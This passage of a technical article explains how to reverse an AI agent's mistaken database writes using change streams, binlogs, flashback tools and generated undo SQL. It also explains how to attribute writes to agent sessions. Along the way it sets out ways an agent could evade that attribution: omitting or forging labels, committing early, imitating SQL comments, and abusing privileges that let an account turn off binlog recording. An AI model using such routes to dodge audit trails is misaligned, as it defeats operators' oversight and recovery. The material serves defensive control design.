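MySQL's equivalent setting is `binlog_row_image`, which applies to the server or to one connection rather than to a table. It takes effect only with row-based logging, so `binlog_format` has to be `ROW`, the default since MySQL 5.7. Mixed mode is not enough because it logs most statements as text, without row values.

| `binlog_row_image` | T1's update of customer 7 | T2's deletion of order 502 |
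|---|---|---|
| `full` (the default) | Before: id 7, credit 100. After: id 7, credit 0 | The whole row |
| `minimal` | Before: id 7. After: credit 0 | Only the key, 502 |
| `noblob` | Same as `full` | The whole row except any BLOB or TEXT columns |

The shop can reverse both changes under `full` but neither under `minimal`. Administrators choose `minimal` to save disk space and network traffic, and replication works well with it. If a table has no primary key or equivalent unique key, MySQL logs all the old columns even under `minimal`, because a replica has no other way to find the row.

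With `noblob`, the before-image leaves out BLOB and TEXT columns unless they are part of the key. If an agent rewrites a customer's profile in a TEXT column, the binlog contains the new text but not the old text.

If `binlog_row_value_options` is set to `PARTIAL_JSON` and a statement edits a JSON column with `JSON_SET`, `JSON_REPLACE` or `JSON_REMOVE`, MySQL can log just the edited part of the document in the after-image. With `full` row images, the before-image still contains the entire old document, so a program can reverse the update. But to check whether the row still holds the agent's version, the program must first apply the logged edit to the old document. According to Debezium's MySQL documentation, administrators should leave this option off because the connector can't process updates in that form.

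Oracle's redo log contains the old values of changed columns because Oracle also logs the information it uses for rollback. But the log may identify a row only by its physical address, which an outside program can't use once the row has moved. Supplemental logging adds more columns to each record. An administrator enables a minimal level for the whole database and can then add the primary key or all columns for particular tables. Even the all-columns level leaves out large objects (LOBs).

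### Turning on full images before the agent writes

These settings do not change existing log records. Suppose the shop notices a problem after T3 and switches the customers table to FULL just before the clerk's correction in T4. T4's event then shows customer 7's credit going from 0 to 20. Its before-image is correct, but it contains the 0 that the agent wrote, and no event contains the earlier 100.

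In PostgreSQL, the shop needs one command for each table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers REPLICA IDENTITY FULL;
ALTER TABLE orders    REPLICA IDENTITY FULL;
```

The command doesn't rewrite the table, but it needs a brief exclusive lock. It has no effect unless logical replication is in use. Until recently, enabling logical replication required a server restart. According to PostgreSQL's version 19 release notes (2026), a restart is no longer necessary if `wal_level` is set to `replica`.

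New tables start with DEFAULT, including any that the agent creates, so the shop should check the setting regularly:

```sql
SELECT relname, relreplident
FROM pg_class
WHERE relkind = 'r' AND relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace;
```

The result is `f` for FULL, `d` for DEFAULT, `i` for an index and `n` for NOTHING. Teams can also put the command into the scripts that create their tables. According to a proposal for the Debezium connector to set the replica identity at startup, a wrong setting can lead to data loss. Debezium now supports this through the `replica.identity.autoset.values` option.

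In MySQL, a change to the server-wide `binlog_row_image` applies only to new connections. An application that keeps a pool of open connections may therefore keep logging minimal images for days, until it reconnects. The agent's software may use such a pool, so it's worth restarting that software after the change.

### Rebuilding old values from earlier events

If the agent ran under DEFAULT, earlier events may still supply the old values. Each insert or update event contains the complete new row, except for unchanged large values, so its after-image is the before-image of the next event for the same key. When T3 sets customer 8's credit to 90, the event from T1 shows that it was 50 before. For T1's change to customer 7, the program has to look further back, perhaps to a purchase last month. If the row has not changed since capture began, the `r` event from Debezium's snapshot can provide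 the old value of 100.

A program can do this continuously by keeping its own copy of every table and saving the old row before applying each event. Golubenco confirms that the events under the default identity are enough to keep such a copy in sync, but warns that this may take a lot of resources and extra code compared with a single `ALTER TABLE`.

The method fails if there is no earlier event, which can happen when capture started without a snapshot or the archive has expired. Kafka can also compact a topic, eventually keeping only the newest event for each key. For customer 7, it would keep the clerk's 20 and remove the original 100. Placeholders make the search longer because the program has to skip them and continue back to the last event with the real text. If a tool has written nulls instead, the program can't tell which ones to skip. Changes to a primary key also need special treatment,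 because Debezium reports them as a deletion under the old key and an insert under the new one.

A gap in the stream is worse, because it produces a wrong value that looks right. Suppose the capture program lost its replication slot for an hour, and a clerk raised customer 7's credit from 70 to 100 during that time. The last event captured before the agent's update gives 70, so an undo based on it would leave the customer's credit 30 too low. Under DEFAULT, the agent's event doesn't include the old credit, so it can't be used to catch the error. Under FULL, the event includes the correct value of 100, and a program that compares it with the previous after-image will also detect the missing event.

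## Generating the statements that undo a change

If the stream has complete before-images, a program can generate the undo statements without knowing what the agent was trying to do. It applies one of three rules to each change event:

- For an insert, it writes a DELETE that finds the new row by its key.
- For a delete, it writes an INSERT containing the whole before-image.
- For an update, it writes an UPDATE that sets the changed columns back to their before-image.

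The program must also work backwards from the last change to the first. T1 raised customer 8's credit from 40 to 50, and T3 raised it from 50 to 90. Undoing T3 and then T1 returns the credit to 50 and then to its original value of 40. Undoing T1 first would leave the credit at 50.

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002) give a formal version in *Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, a paper about repairing a database after an attacker's transactions have committed. Suppose a transaction makes *n* updates, and update *i* changes item *x<sub>i</sub>* from the value *b<sub>i</sub>* to something else. The undo transaction then writes the before-values in reverse order:

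*x<sub>n</sub>* ← *b<sub>n</sub>*, *x<sub>n−1</sub>* ← *b<sub>n−1</sub>*, …, *x*<sub>1</sub> ← *b*<sub>1</sub>

If the transaction updated an item several times, the before-value from the first update is written last, so the item ends with the value it had before the transaction started. Inserts and deletes work the same way if "no row" counts as a value. This assumes that nobody else has written to the items since, and much of the paper deals with later transactions that used the bad data.

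### The SQL that undoes T1, T2 and T3

Suppose the shop notices the problem straight after T3, before the clerk, the refund job or the warehouse has done anything. This transaction undoes all six changes:

```sql
BEGIN;

-- undo T3
UPDATE customers SET credit = 50 WHERE id = 8;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'open' WHERE id = 501;

-- undo T2
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 504;
INSERT INTO orders (id, customer_id, status, total)
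VALUES (502, 8, 'open', 25);

-- undo T1
UPDATE customers SET credit = 40 WHERE id = 8;
UPDATE customers SET credit = 100 WHERE id = 7;

COMMIT;
```

A generator could merge the two updates of customer 8 into one that sets the credit to 40. Separate statements are easier to check because each corresponds to one change event.

Reverse order also helps with foreign keys. If the agent created a customer and then an order for that customer, the undo transaction deletes the order first. Deleting the customer first would fail because the order would still refer to it.

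### MariaDB's flashback option

MariaDB, a database descended from MySQL, has these rules built into `mariadb-binlog`, its program for reading binlogs, through the `--flashback` option added in version 10.2.4. The option turns inserts into deletes and deletes into inserts, and swaps the SET and WHERE parts of updates. It then reverses the order of the rows within each event and of the events themselves.

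The server must use row-based logging with full row images, as must a server whose binlogs any of the other MySQL tools described here will reverse. None of these tools can bring back a dropped or truncated table. An administrator chooses a range of the binlog by time or, more precisely, by position:

```bash
mariadb-binlog --flashback --start-position=4520 \
    --stop-position=6184 mysql-bin.000031 > undo.sql
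```

The output file contains encoded binlog events that the database client can load, not readable SQL. An administrator can make a second, decoded copy to review. Przemysław Malkowski of Percona, a database company, did this in 2018 when he tried the MariaDB tool on Percona's version of MySQL 5.7. He deleted all 200 rows of a table, checked that the decoded copy contained 200 inserts, and loaded the encoded file, which restored the rows. He had to set the tool to start just after the transaction's BEGIN and stop just before its COMMIT.

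Malkowski's second test was on a server that used global transaction identifiers (GTIDs), which MySQL and MariaDB implement differently. The server rejected the file until he added an identifier by hand. He also warns that the tool can't read encrypted or compressed binlogs.

The decoded copy is only for reading. MariaDB's *Flashback* advises against the `-v` and `-vv` options, which add readable comments, because they can cause problems when loading the file, although the page's own examples use `-vv`. In MariaDB's *flashback does not correcly revert update/replace statements*, a user ran flashback with `-v` on a table of cities and found that the checksums before and after differed. Three cities still had the mistaken population of 99,999,999, and two rows overwritten by REPLACE statements still had the wrong contents. According to a developer's comment on a related report, the problem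 has since been fixed. The checksum comparison is still worth copying because flashback gave no sign of the failure.

Flashback can also fail when limited to one table. In MariaDB's *update multi tables, mysqlbinlog errors occur*, a user changed three tables with a single statement and then tried to reverse only one of them. Depending on the table chosen, flashback produced either wrong results or a file that the server rejected. MariaDB's *Flashback and foreign key* reports that flashback can't reverse deletions caused by a foreign key's ON DELETE CASCADE rule, because those deletions don't appear in the binlog.

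Flashback holds the reversed events in memory, so undoing a very large mistake may require a machine with more memory. If Flashback can't decode a row, it prints an error and exits with status 1. MariaDB's manual suggests piping the output into the database client, but most shells report only the status of the last command in a pipeline, so a script could miss the failure. Writing the output to a file first avoids this.

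### Other tools for the MySQL family

MySQL's own `mysqlbinlog` has no flashback option, but several open-source tools fill the gap.

| Tool | Input | Output | Documented server versions | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MariaDB `--flashback` | Binlog files | Reversed binlog events | MariaDB 10.2.4 and later | Part of MariaDB; the manual covers changes in version 13.1 |
| binlog2sql | A running server | SQL text | MySQL 5.6 and 5.7; 8.0 with a specific client library | Last code change around 2022 |
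| my2sql | A running server or saved binlog files | SQL text and transaction statistics | MySQL up to 8.0; MariaDB | Transaction markers still on the to-do list in mid-2024 |
| MyFlash | Binlog files | A reversed binlog file | MySQL 5.6 and 5.7 | Documentation stops at MySQL 5.7 |
| reverse_sql | A running server and one binlog file at a time | SQL text, with the original statements as comments | MySQL 5.7 and 8.0; MariaDB | In working use in 2025 |

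Support for MySQL 8.0 ended in April 2026, so a team on a newer version should test any of the last four tools before relying on it.

binlog2sql, a Python program by Cao Danfeng, connects to the server as a replica would and looks up the column names there. In a test by Percona, it reversed an update that had changed a row's status from "A" to "NA". Written in the same style, the inverse of T3's change to customer 8 would be:

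```sql
UPDATE customers SET id=8, credit=50
WHERE id=8 AND credit=90 LIMIT 1;
```

The WHERE clause lists every column, so the statement does nothing if someone has changed the row since. Percona's guide covers rollback only for deletes and updates, so the shop should check on a test table that the tool also removes inserted rows, such as order 504. binlog2sql can't read encrypted or compressed binlogs. In mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms' *danfengcao / binlog2sql* listed 76 open issues and no code changes in about two years.

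my2sql, written in Go, is much faster. Its README on GitHub reports that it took 1 minute 40 seconds to generate undo SQL from a 1.1 GB binlog, compared with 65 minutes for binlog2sql. That difference matters when customers are waiting for their data. In Aikesheng Open Source Community's *Using my2sql*, the tool reversed a deletion of 5,000 rows, and the table's checksum then matched the original.

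The main weakness of my2sql is the lack of BEGIN and COMMIT in its output. In autocommit mode, each of those 5,000 inserts commits separately, so an error at insert 3,000 leaves the first 2,999 in place. A reviewer can add BEGIN at the top of the file and COMMIT at the end, but the file doesn't show where the agent's own transactions began and ended. The table's structure must also stay the same throughout the chosen range. my2sql can log in to MySQL 8.0 only with the older `mysql_native_password` method, which MySQL 8.4 disables by default and MySQL 9.0 removed. According to modb.pro, binlog compression must also be off on MySQL 8.0.

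MyFlash, a tool from the Chinese company Meituan, filters and reverses the events in a binlog and writes a new binlog file, much like MariaDB's option (Meituan Technology Team, *MyFlash*). Its documentation lists only MySQL 5.6 and 5.7. A tester writing on InfoQ got it to work on GreatSQL 8.0.32-26, a database based on MySQL, but one successful test is a weak basis for using it on a production server.

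reverse_sql produces the most convenient file for review, with each original statement as a comment above its inverse. *误操作后快速恢复数据 binlog 解析为反向 SQL*, a guide for GreatSQL users from 2025, includes a complete sample. It also reveals four problems:

- The sample is in the original order, not reversed. It covers ten inserts followed by an update to row 5. If someone ran the whole file from top to bottom, the statement deleting row 5 would look for the salary of 10,500 from before the update and find nothing. The last statement in the file would then restore that salary, and the row would stay in the table. The guide's author avoids this by picking out only the statement needed.
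- According to the guide, the tool stops if the binlog settings are wrong. But the condition it quotes joins the two tests with "and", so a server with row-based logging and minimal row images would pass. It is safer to check both settings by hand.
- If a value contains a line break, only the first line of the original statement becomes a comment. The rest stays in the file as live SQL. An agent might have saved a customer message containing the line `DELETE FROM orders;`, which the server could then execute.
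- The `--replace` option turns updates into REPLACE statements. These overwrite the row even if someone has changed it since. MySQL carries out a REPLACE by deleting the old row and inserting a new one, which can also delete rows in other tables that refer to it.

### Oracle's undo SQL and LogMiner

Oracle can generate undo statements itself. It keeps old values in undo data, mainly to roll back open transactions and keep query results consistent. Flashback Transaction Query uses this data to fill the `FLASHBACK_TRANSACTION_QUERY` view, whose `UNDO_SQL` column contains a SQL statement to reverse each change. An administrator must have enabled supplemental logging, and the user needs the `SELECT ANY TRANSACTION` privilege. The old values are available only until Oracle discards the undo data.

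In an example from Oracle, a mistaken transaction raises Mike's salary from 555 to 655, adds a Finance department and then deletes Mike's row. In simplified form, `UNDO_SQL` contains:

```sql
INSERT INTO emp (empno, empname, salary) VALUES (111, 'Mike', 655);
DELETE FROM dept WHERE ROWID = 'AAATjuAAEAAAAJrAAB';
UPDATE emp SET salary = 555 WHERE ROWID = 'AAATjsAAEAAAAJ7AAA';
```

A ROWID is a row's physical address. Oracle warns that the INSERT may put Mike's row at a different address. The last statement would then not update it, leaving his salary at 655. Oracle can also reuse a deleted row's address, so the statement could change another employee's salary. Replacing the ROWID with `empno = 111` avoids both problems.

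Oracle's `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT` procedure runs compensating statements itself and has options for dealing with later transactions that depend on the one being reversed.

LogMiner similarly generates undo statements, but from the redo log. Its `V$LOGMNR_CONTENTS` view shows the original change in the `SQL_REDO` column and its inverse in `SQL_UNDO`. LogMiner can also read archived redo logs, so it may still find a change after Oracle has discarded the undo data. Its `NO_ROWID_IN_STMT` option leaves ROWIDs out of the statements, which then identify rows by the key columns that supplemental logging adds.

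### A generator for PostgreSQL

The same rules work on PostgreSQL's change events. A generator that reads the agent's events from Debezium could work like this:

```text
for each of the agent's events, newest first:

  if op is r:   skip it (a snapshot row, not a change)
  if op is t:   stop and report it (TRUNCATE has no row values)

  if op is c:   write DELETE FROM table
                  WHERE key and other columns match after

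  if op is d:   stop if the old row is incomplete
                write INSERT INTO table (all columns) VALUES (before)

  if op is u:   stop if the old row is incomplete
                changed = columns that differ between before and after,
                          ignoring placeholders in after
                write UPDATE table SET changed = values from before
                  WHERE key matches after
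                  AND changed columns match after

  write "expected rows: 1" as a comment
```

For T3's change to customer 8, this produces `UPDATE customers SET credit = 50 WHERE id = 8 AND credit = 90`. Because of the added `AND credit = 90`, the statement matches no rows if the credit has changed from 90. Unlike binlog2sql's version, it still works if someone has since changed the customer's address.

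An incomplete old row can be hard to detect. Under the default replica identity, Debezium's event for a deleted row fills every column except the key with nulls, and the generator can't distinguish these from real nulls without a record of the table's replica identity at the time. The check is easier for a generator that reads pgoutput directly, because pgoutput marks a complete old row with the letter O and a key with the letter K. However, that generator must also keep track of the separate messages in which pgoutput describes each table's columns.

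The generator has to convert some values back into SQL. In Debezium's JSON, a date is usually a number of days since 1970, and a decimal is by default a string of encoded bytes. Text needs quoting, preferably by a database library, because the agent may have written apostrophes or SQL into it. An INSERT that restores a deleted row can't include computed columns. If PostgreSQL always generates the table's ids, the INSERT also needs `OVERRIDING SYSTEM VALUE` to restore the old id.

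### Finding the right row

Most of the remaining difficulties are in the WHERE clause, and matching rows on a primary key usually solves them. my2sql uses the key by default and uses all columns only with its `-full-columns` option.

**No primary key.** The generator has to compare every column, and several rows may be identical. Suppose the shop has a keyless table of loyalty points in which customer 8 already has two entries of 5 points, and the agent adds a third. A DELETE that matches on customer and points removes all three. binlog2sql adds `LIMIT 1` to prevent this, but the statements in the reverse_sql sample have no limit. Removing any one of the three is fine because they are identical. PostgreSQL doesn't allow LIMIT in a DELETE, so the generator can select one row's physical address, its `ctid`, in the same statement:

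```sql
DELETE FROM points
WHERE ctid = (SELECT ctid FROM points
              WHERE customer_id = 8 AND amount = 5 LIMIT 1);
```

If the agent changes a row's primary key, for example by renumbering order 501 as 601, the undo statement must look for 601 and set the id back to 501. Debezium records this change as a delete and an insert. Reversing them separately would delete order 601, which might fail if a shipment refers to it. Each event has a message header containing the other event's key, so the generator can combine the two into one UPDATE.

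A 4-byte floating-point column can't store 0.1 exactly. The condition `price = 0.1` can therefore fail on a row that displays 0.1, because the database compares the stored value with a more precise 0.1. If the table has a key, it's best to leave floating-point columns out of the WHERE clause. The undo statement also needs enough digits to restore the original value exactly, up to 9 for a 4-byte number and 17 for an 8-byte number.

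The condition `phone = NULL` is never true in SQL, even for a row with no phone number. The generator should write `phone IS NULL` or use a comparison that treats two nulls as equal, which is `<=>` in MySQL and `IS NOT DISTINCT FROM` in PostgreSQL.

A tool that reads the log with the wrong character set can restore garbled names or fail to find them. reverse_sql uses `utf8` by default, which in MySQL has long meant a version that doesn't support emoji, so `utf8mb4` is usually the better choice. MySQL's default text comparison also ignores case and accents, so in a table without a key, a condition meant for "Zoë" may match "zoe" instead.

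MySQL stores a TIMESTAMP in UTC and converts it to the time zone of each connection. my2sql writes these values in the local time zone of the machine it runs on unless the user sets its `-tl` option. If someone generates the SQL file in Shanghai and loads it through a connection set to UTC, every restored TIMESTAMP will be eight hours late, and `WHERE` conditions on those columns will fail to match. Generating the file in UTC and putting `SET time_zone = '+00:00'` at the top prevents this. The `-tl` option also affects my2sql's start and end times, so a wrong setting can select the wrong part of the log.

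### Reviewing the file and counting rows

All these tools can write their output to a file, and the shop should always do this before running anything. The reviewer can then compare the file with the row record, remove statements that touch other people's work, and add BEGIN and COMMIT. For T1 to T3, the file should contain six statements, each affecting one row. If there is time, a trial run on a copy of the database is worthwhile.

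Row counts matter because an UPDATE or DELETE that finds no row doesn't cause an error. In PostgreSQL, the generator can put a check around each statement:

```sql
DO $$
DECLARE n integer;
BEGIN
  UPDATE customers SET credit = 50 WHERE id = 8 AND credit = 90;
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n <> 1 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'customer 8: expected 1 row, found %', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

If the count is wrong, the exception aborts the surrounding transaction, so none of the undo takes effect. A count of zero usually means someone has changed the row or a value in the WHERE clause has the wrong format. A count above one means the condition wasn't specific enough, although `LIMIT 1` hides this by capping the count.

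In MySQL, a small script can run the statements, check each row count and commit only if all the counts are right. By default, MySQL counts only the rows an UPDATE changed, so it leaves out any matching row that already has its old value. The script should therefore use the number of matched rows instead.

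## Linking change events to the agent session that caused them

An undo generator must identify the transactions to reverse. In the shop these are T1, T2 and T3, but nothing in the stream marks them as the agent's. According to PostgreSQL's *Logical Replication Message Formats*, each transaction in the stream begins with a message containing its number, commit time and final log position. Neither that message nor the row events include the database user, the application's name or the SQL statement. The agent's prompt never reaches the database.

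In *Auditing via logical decoding*, Scott describes running into this in 2018, when his company wanted to replace its slow audit triggers with log-based capture. He calls the omission understandable because replication doesn't need that information.

Even the database username may not identify the agent. Many applications use a connection pool, which keeps a few database connections open and lends them to programs as needed. These programs usually share one login, so the agent, the clerk's screen and the refund job all appear in the database as the same user. Some pools, such as PgBouncer in transaction mode, lend a connection for only one transaction at a time, so a label that the agent's software sets once per connection can end up on another program's writes.

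The shop therefore has to add the link while the agent is writing. Suppose the agent's session has the identifier `s42`.

### A separate login for each agent

The simplest step is to give the agent its own database account, which PostgreSQL calls a role:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_support LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE
  ON customers, orders TO agent_support;
```

The agent can't forge this login without another account's password. It may be able to switch roles with `SET ROLE`, but that changes only `current_user`, so a trigger or audit log should record `session_user`, which only a superuser can change. The pool must also keep separate connections for this role, or the agent's writes will be recorded under the same login as other clients' writes.

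A login doesn't appear in the change stream, so something else has to record it. A login also identifies the agent rather than the session, and one agent may run fifty tasks a day. Giving each session its own short-lived role distinguishes the sessions, but it requires more connections and leaves more accounts to clean up.

### A row or a message in the same transaction

The agent's software can write the session identifier to a table as part of each transaction:

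```sql
CREATE TABLE agent_transactions (
  txid          xid8 PRIMARY KEY DEFAULT pg_current_xact_id(),
  login         text DEFAULT session_user,
  agent_session text NOT NULL
);
GRANT INSERT (agent_session) ON agent_transactions TO agent_support;

BEGIN;
INSERT INTO agent_transactions (agent_session) VALUES ('s42');
UPDATE customers SET credit = 0 WHERE id = 7;
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 10 WHERE id = 8;
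COMMIT;
```

The stream now contains three events with T1's transaction number, 901, and one of them includes `s42`. The agent can fill in only the `agent_session` column, so it can't supply a false login or transaction number. This method works with any tool that captures the new table and groups changes by transaction. It also works with connection pooling, because the label belongs to the transaction, not the connection.

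PostgreSQL can do the same without a table. Its `pg_logical_emit_message` function writes a message straight into the WAL:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(true, 'agent', '{"session":"s42"}');
UPDATE customers SET credit = 0 WHERE id = 7;
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 10 WHERE id = 8;
COMMIT;
```

The first argument makes the message part of the transaction, so it disappears if the transaction rolls back. The second is a prefix that readers can use to recognize this kind of message. Debezium delivers such messages if it uses the pgoutput plugin on PostgreSQL 14 or later. In shortened form, the event looks like this, with the content in Base64:

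```json
{
  "op": "m",
  "source": { "txId": 901, "table": "" },
  "message": {
    "prefix": "agent",
    "content": "eyJzZXNzaW9uIjoiczQyIn0="
  }
}
```

An article in Postgres Weekly shows how to copy this information onto the row events. A small program written for Apache Flink, a stream-processing system, stores the latest audit message and adds its content to every following event with the same `txId`. When the `txId` changes, the program discards the message, so events from transactions without an audit message stay unlabelled. This adds one small record per transaction, far less than an audit row for every change.

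The program relies on receiving the message before the rows. Debezium normally sends messages and table changes to separate Kafka topics, so a program that reads from Kafka may see T1's updates first and must wait for the label. It should match the label to the updates using `txId` in the `source` block. Kudryashov reported in *Change event for a logical decoding message doesn't contain `transaction` field* that message events lack Debezium's separate transaction field even when an administrator has switched it on. PostgreSQL's stream also carries only 32 bits of the transaction number, so the value repeats after about four billion transactions, and a search through a long archive should compare commit times as well.

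If the first argument is `false`, the message stays in the log even after a rollback. This helps record what an agent tried to do, but Debezium's event then has no `txId` to match with change events.

### Making the label compulsory

An agent that writes its own SQL can leave out the row or message, or put another session's identifier in it. It's better to have this added by a proxy, a program that passes all the agent's statements to the database. The proxy tracks which session it is serving, so it can open a transaction, add the row or message, forward the agent's SQL and commit. The database should accept the agent's login only from the proxy's address, or the agent could connect directly.

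The agent can still make an unlabelled write by sending `UPDATE ...; COMMIT; UPDATE ...`, because its COMMIT ends the labelled transaction before the second update runs. The proxy can refuse statements that control transactions, but it has to parse the SQL correctly to find them.

The database can close this gap itself. Scott considered writing the missing details into a logical message from a trigger on each table or from a hook inside the server. A trigger version for the shop could look like this:

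```sql
CREATE FUNCTION emit_writer() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
  PERFORM pg_logical_emit_message(true, 'writer',
    json_build_object(
      'login',   session_user,
      'session', current_setting('shop.agent_session', true)
    )::text);
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER customers_writer
BEFORE INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE OR TRUNCATE ON customers
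FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION emit_writer();
```

This trigger runs once per statement, so an update of 100,000 rows adds one message instead of 100,000 audit rows. It labels everyone's writes, which also helps the shop identify the clerk behind T4. The proxy sets the session with `SET LOCAL shop.agent_session = 's42'`. This setting lasts only until the transaction ends, so it can't carry over to the next transaction on a pooled connection. If the agent commits early, its next update is labeled with an empty session but the right login.

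The agent can still change `shop.agent_session`, because any user can set such a variable. Only the login is reliable, and it identifies the session only if each session has its own login. The administrator should also revoke the agent's right to call `pg_logical_emit_message` directly and, as with the audit triggers, extend the setup to every new table.

### SQL comments and tagged transactions in MySQL

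The MySQL setting that stores original statements alongside the row events is `binlog_rows_query_log_events`. With it on, a proxy can put the session identifier in a comment:

```sql
UPDATE /* agent_session=s42 */ customers
SET credit = 0 WHERE id = 7;
```

van Eeden (2014), in *'Disadvantages of row-based replication' needs update for query_log_events*, points out that `mysqlbinlog -vv` then displays the statement. According to Debezium's issue tracker, the MySQL connector can also copy it into its events.

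Comments work well with pooling because they are sent with each statement, but the proxy must add one to every statement. It should remove any comments the agent writes, since the agent could imitate the label. Identifiers should contain only letters, digits and underscores, because `*/` in an identifier would end the comment and the database would treat the rest as SQL. Some clients strip comments before sending a statement, as MySQL's command-line client has long done by default, so the shop should check that the comments reach the binlog.

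MySQL also offers a label for whole transactions. Each transaction has a GTID made up of the server's identifier and a sequence number, and since version 8.3 a tag can stand between them. MySQL's *Extending GTID with tags to identify group of transactions* describes how to set one:

```sql
SET SESSION gtid_next = 'AUTOMATIC:agent_s42';
-- T1, T2 and T3 run here
SET SESSION gtid_next = 'AUTOMATIC';
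```

MySQL numbers the transactions under each tag separately and without gaps, so the agent's three transactions end in `agent_s42:1`, `agent_s42:2` and `agent_s42:3`. A missing number would show that the archive is incomplete. The shop can extract exactly these transactions from a binlog file:

```bash
mysqlbinlog -vv \
  --include-gtids='3E11FA47-71CA-11E1-9E33-C80AA9429562:agent_s42:1-3' \
  mysql-bin.000031
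```

The tag stays on the connection until it is reset, so in a connection pool it can pass to the next client. Setting a tag also requires two privileges. The second is usually `SESSION_VARIABLES_ADMIN`, which also lets an account turn off binlog recording for its own session. If a proxy sets tags on the agent's connection, the agent's account needs both privileges, so the proxy must block any SET statement the agent sends.

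A GTID tag can have up to 32 letters, digits and underscores, and can't start with a digit. MySQL's *Provide more precise examples to explain usage of gtid tags* shows the server rejecting `tag-olap` because of its hyphen. An ordinary UUID fails for the same reason. Removing its hyphens leaves exactly 32 characters, but the first is often a digit.

MySQL's *GTID Format and Storage* explains that a tag counts as part of the server's identifier in sets of GTIDs. Each new tag therefore adds an entry that can't merge with the others, so giving thousands of sessions their own tags would make these sets very long. Using one tag per agent and recording the session ID in a comment would be more practical.

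Other software may not be able to read tags. Readyset's *Replication Internals* shows that MySQL stores a tagged GTID in a new type of binlog event with a completely different encoding, so older binlog readers need an update. In Percona's *Replication fails and the node becomes Inconsistent if transaction is committed*, one tagged insert on a three-node cluster caused errors on the other two nodes, and the cluster marked the first node as inconsistent. Several of the MySQL undo tools predate tags, so the shop should test its whole chain of tools before using them.

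### Named transactions in Oracle

In Oracle, a program can name a transaction before its first change:

```sql
SET TRANSACTION NAME 'agent_s42';
UPDATE customers SET credit = 0 WHERE id = 7;
COMMIT;
```

LogMiner shows the transaction name in its `TX_NAME` column, and the `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT` procedure accepts names as well as transaction numbers. The name ends with the transaction, so it can't carry over to the next session that uses a pooled connection, but the proxy has to set it again after every commit. An agent with direct access could omit the name or choose a false one. LogMiner's `USERNAME` column normally contains the login, so it is a useful check.

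### Matching changes with an audit log

A database audit log records who ran which statement, and the shop can match it with the change stream afterwards. On PostgreSQL, the pgAudit extension writes these records to the server log. Replying to Scott, the PostgreSQL developer Stephen Frost explained that each line also includes whatever the administrator has put in `log_line_prefix`:

```text
log_line_prefix = '%m user=%u app=%a xid=%x '
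```

This adds the time, user, application name and transaction number. The number may be 0 for the first write in a transaction, because PostgreSQL assigns a number only when a transaction needs one, and pgAudit may log the statement before then. In autocommit mode this can affect every write, because each is the first in its transaction. To avoid this, the proxy can open a transaction and call `pg_current_xact_id()`, which assigns the number, before it forwards the agent's statement.

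Without a transaction number, the shop has to match records by time. That may work at night, but on a busy server several transactions can change the same table within a millisecond. The application name is also weak evidence because the client chooses it. The audit log's advantage is that it can include SELECT statements, which the change stream never includes.

| Method | With a shared pool | Can the agent omit or forge it? | Enforcement |
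|---|---|---|---|
| Separate login | Fails if all programs use one login | No, without another account's password | Server authentication and separate connections |
| Row in the same transaction | Works | Yes | Proxy, or a trigger that rejects writes without a label |
| PostgreSQL logical message | Works if the message is transactional | Yes, if the agent sends it | Proxy, or a trigger that sends it |
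| SQL comment in MySQL | Works if every statement has one | Yes | Proxy that adds its own comments and removes others |
| MySQL tagged GTID | Can pass to the next borrower | Yes, with the required privileges | Proxy that resets tags and blocks SET |
| Oracle transaction name | Works if set for each transaction | Yes | Proxy |
| Audit log | Works poorly with a shared login | It can fake the application name but not the login | Server-wide audit settings |

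On PostgreSQL, the best combination is a separate login, a proxy that sets the session, and the statement trigger. The trigger still records the login if the proxy fails to label a transaction. On MySQL, a separate login with comments is the easiest choice, but a row written in the same transaction works well if the capture tool can't read the comments.

### Triggers, queued jobs and the refund

Suppose a trigger adds a row to a `credit_history` table whenever a customer's credit changes. T1 changes two customers, so the trigger adds two rows. These rows have the same transaction number as the updates, 901, so a search for `s42` finds all four changes even though the agent never mentioned the history table. Any label that belongs to the transaction also covers the writes made by its triggers.

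The agent's label doesn't cover T5. The refund job connects with its own login, finds order 501 cancelled and inserts the refund in a new transaction, T5, so the refund's event contains T5's number and the job's label. Similarly, if the agent queues a task by inserting it into a `jobs` table, that insert has the agent's label, but the worker's later writes do not.

Programs can pass the session identifier on. If the `jobs` row includes `s42`, the worker can copy it into its own label. For the refund, the orders table would need a column with the session that last changed the order's status. The refund job should copy that value into `caused_by`, separate from the login that made the write. Otherwise, an undo generator that selects everything labelled `s42` would delete the refund's row, although the customer already has the money. Unlabelled refunds are harder to find because the shop has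 to work out which programs read the agent's data.

The undo transaction also needs its own label, such as `undo_s42`, so that nobody mistakes the repair for ordinary work on the same rows.

### One identifier for everything an agent touches

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released October 2026) proposes extending this idea beyond the database. Each agent task would carry one transaction identifier into every system it touches, including the agent's own software, its tools and outside services. Identifiers could also nest, so the system could cancel work handed to a sub-agent without cancelling the rest of the task.

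They distinguish three kinds of state by who can observe it, whether anyone can reverse it and whether anyone can reproduce it after a failure:

- **Agent-local state** includes the model's context, its tool calls and its unsaved files. Only the agent can observe it. A snapshot can restore the files, but running the model again may not reproduce the same context.
- **Orchestrator state** belongs to the program that assigns tasks to agents. It includes the plan and the status of each task, and the orchestrator can log and reverse it freely.
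- **External state** includes databases, code repositories and web services. Everyone with access can observe it, and once a change has taken effect there, reversal may require compensation.

A task's "footprint" is everything it reads and writes across all three. With the identifier and the footprint, an orchestrator could cancel a task by reversing its writes, and could find other tasks that had read them. The shop's change stream records only writes to the database part of the external state.

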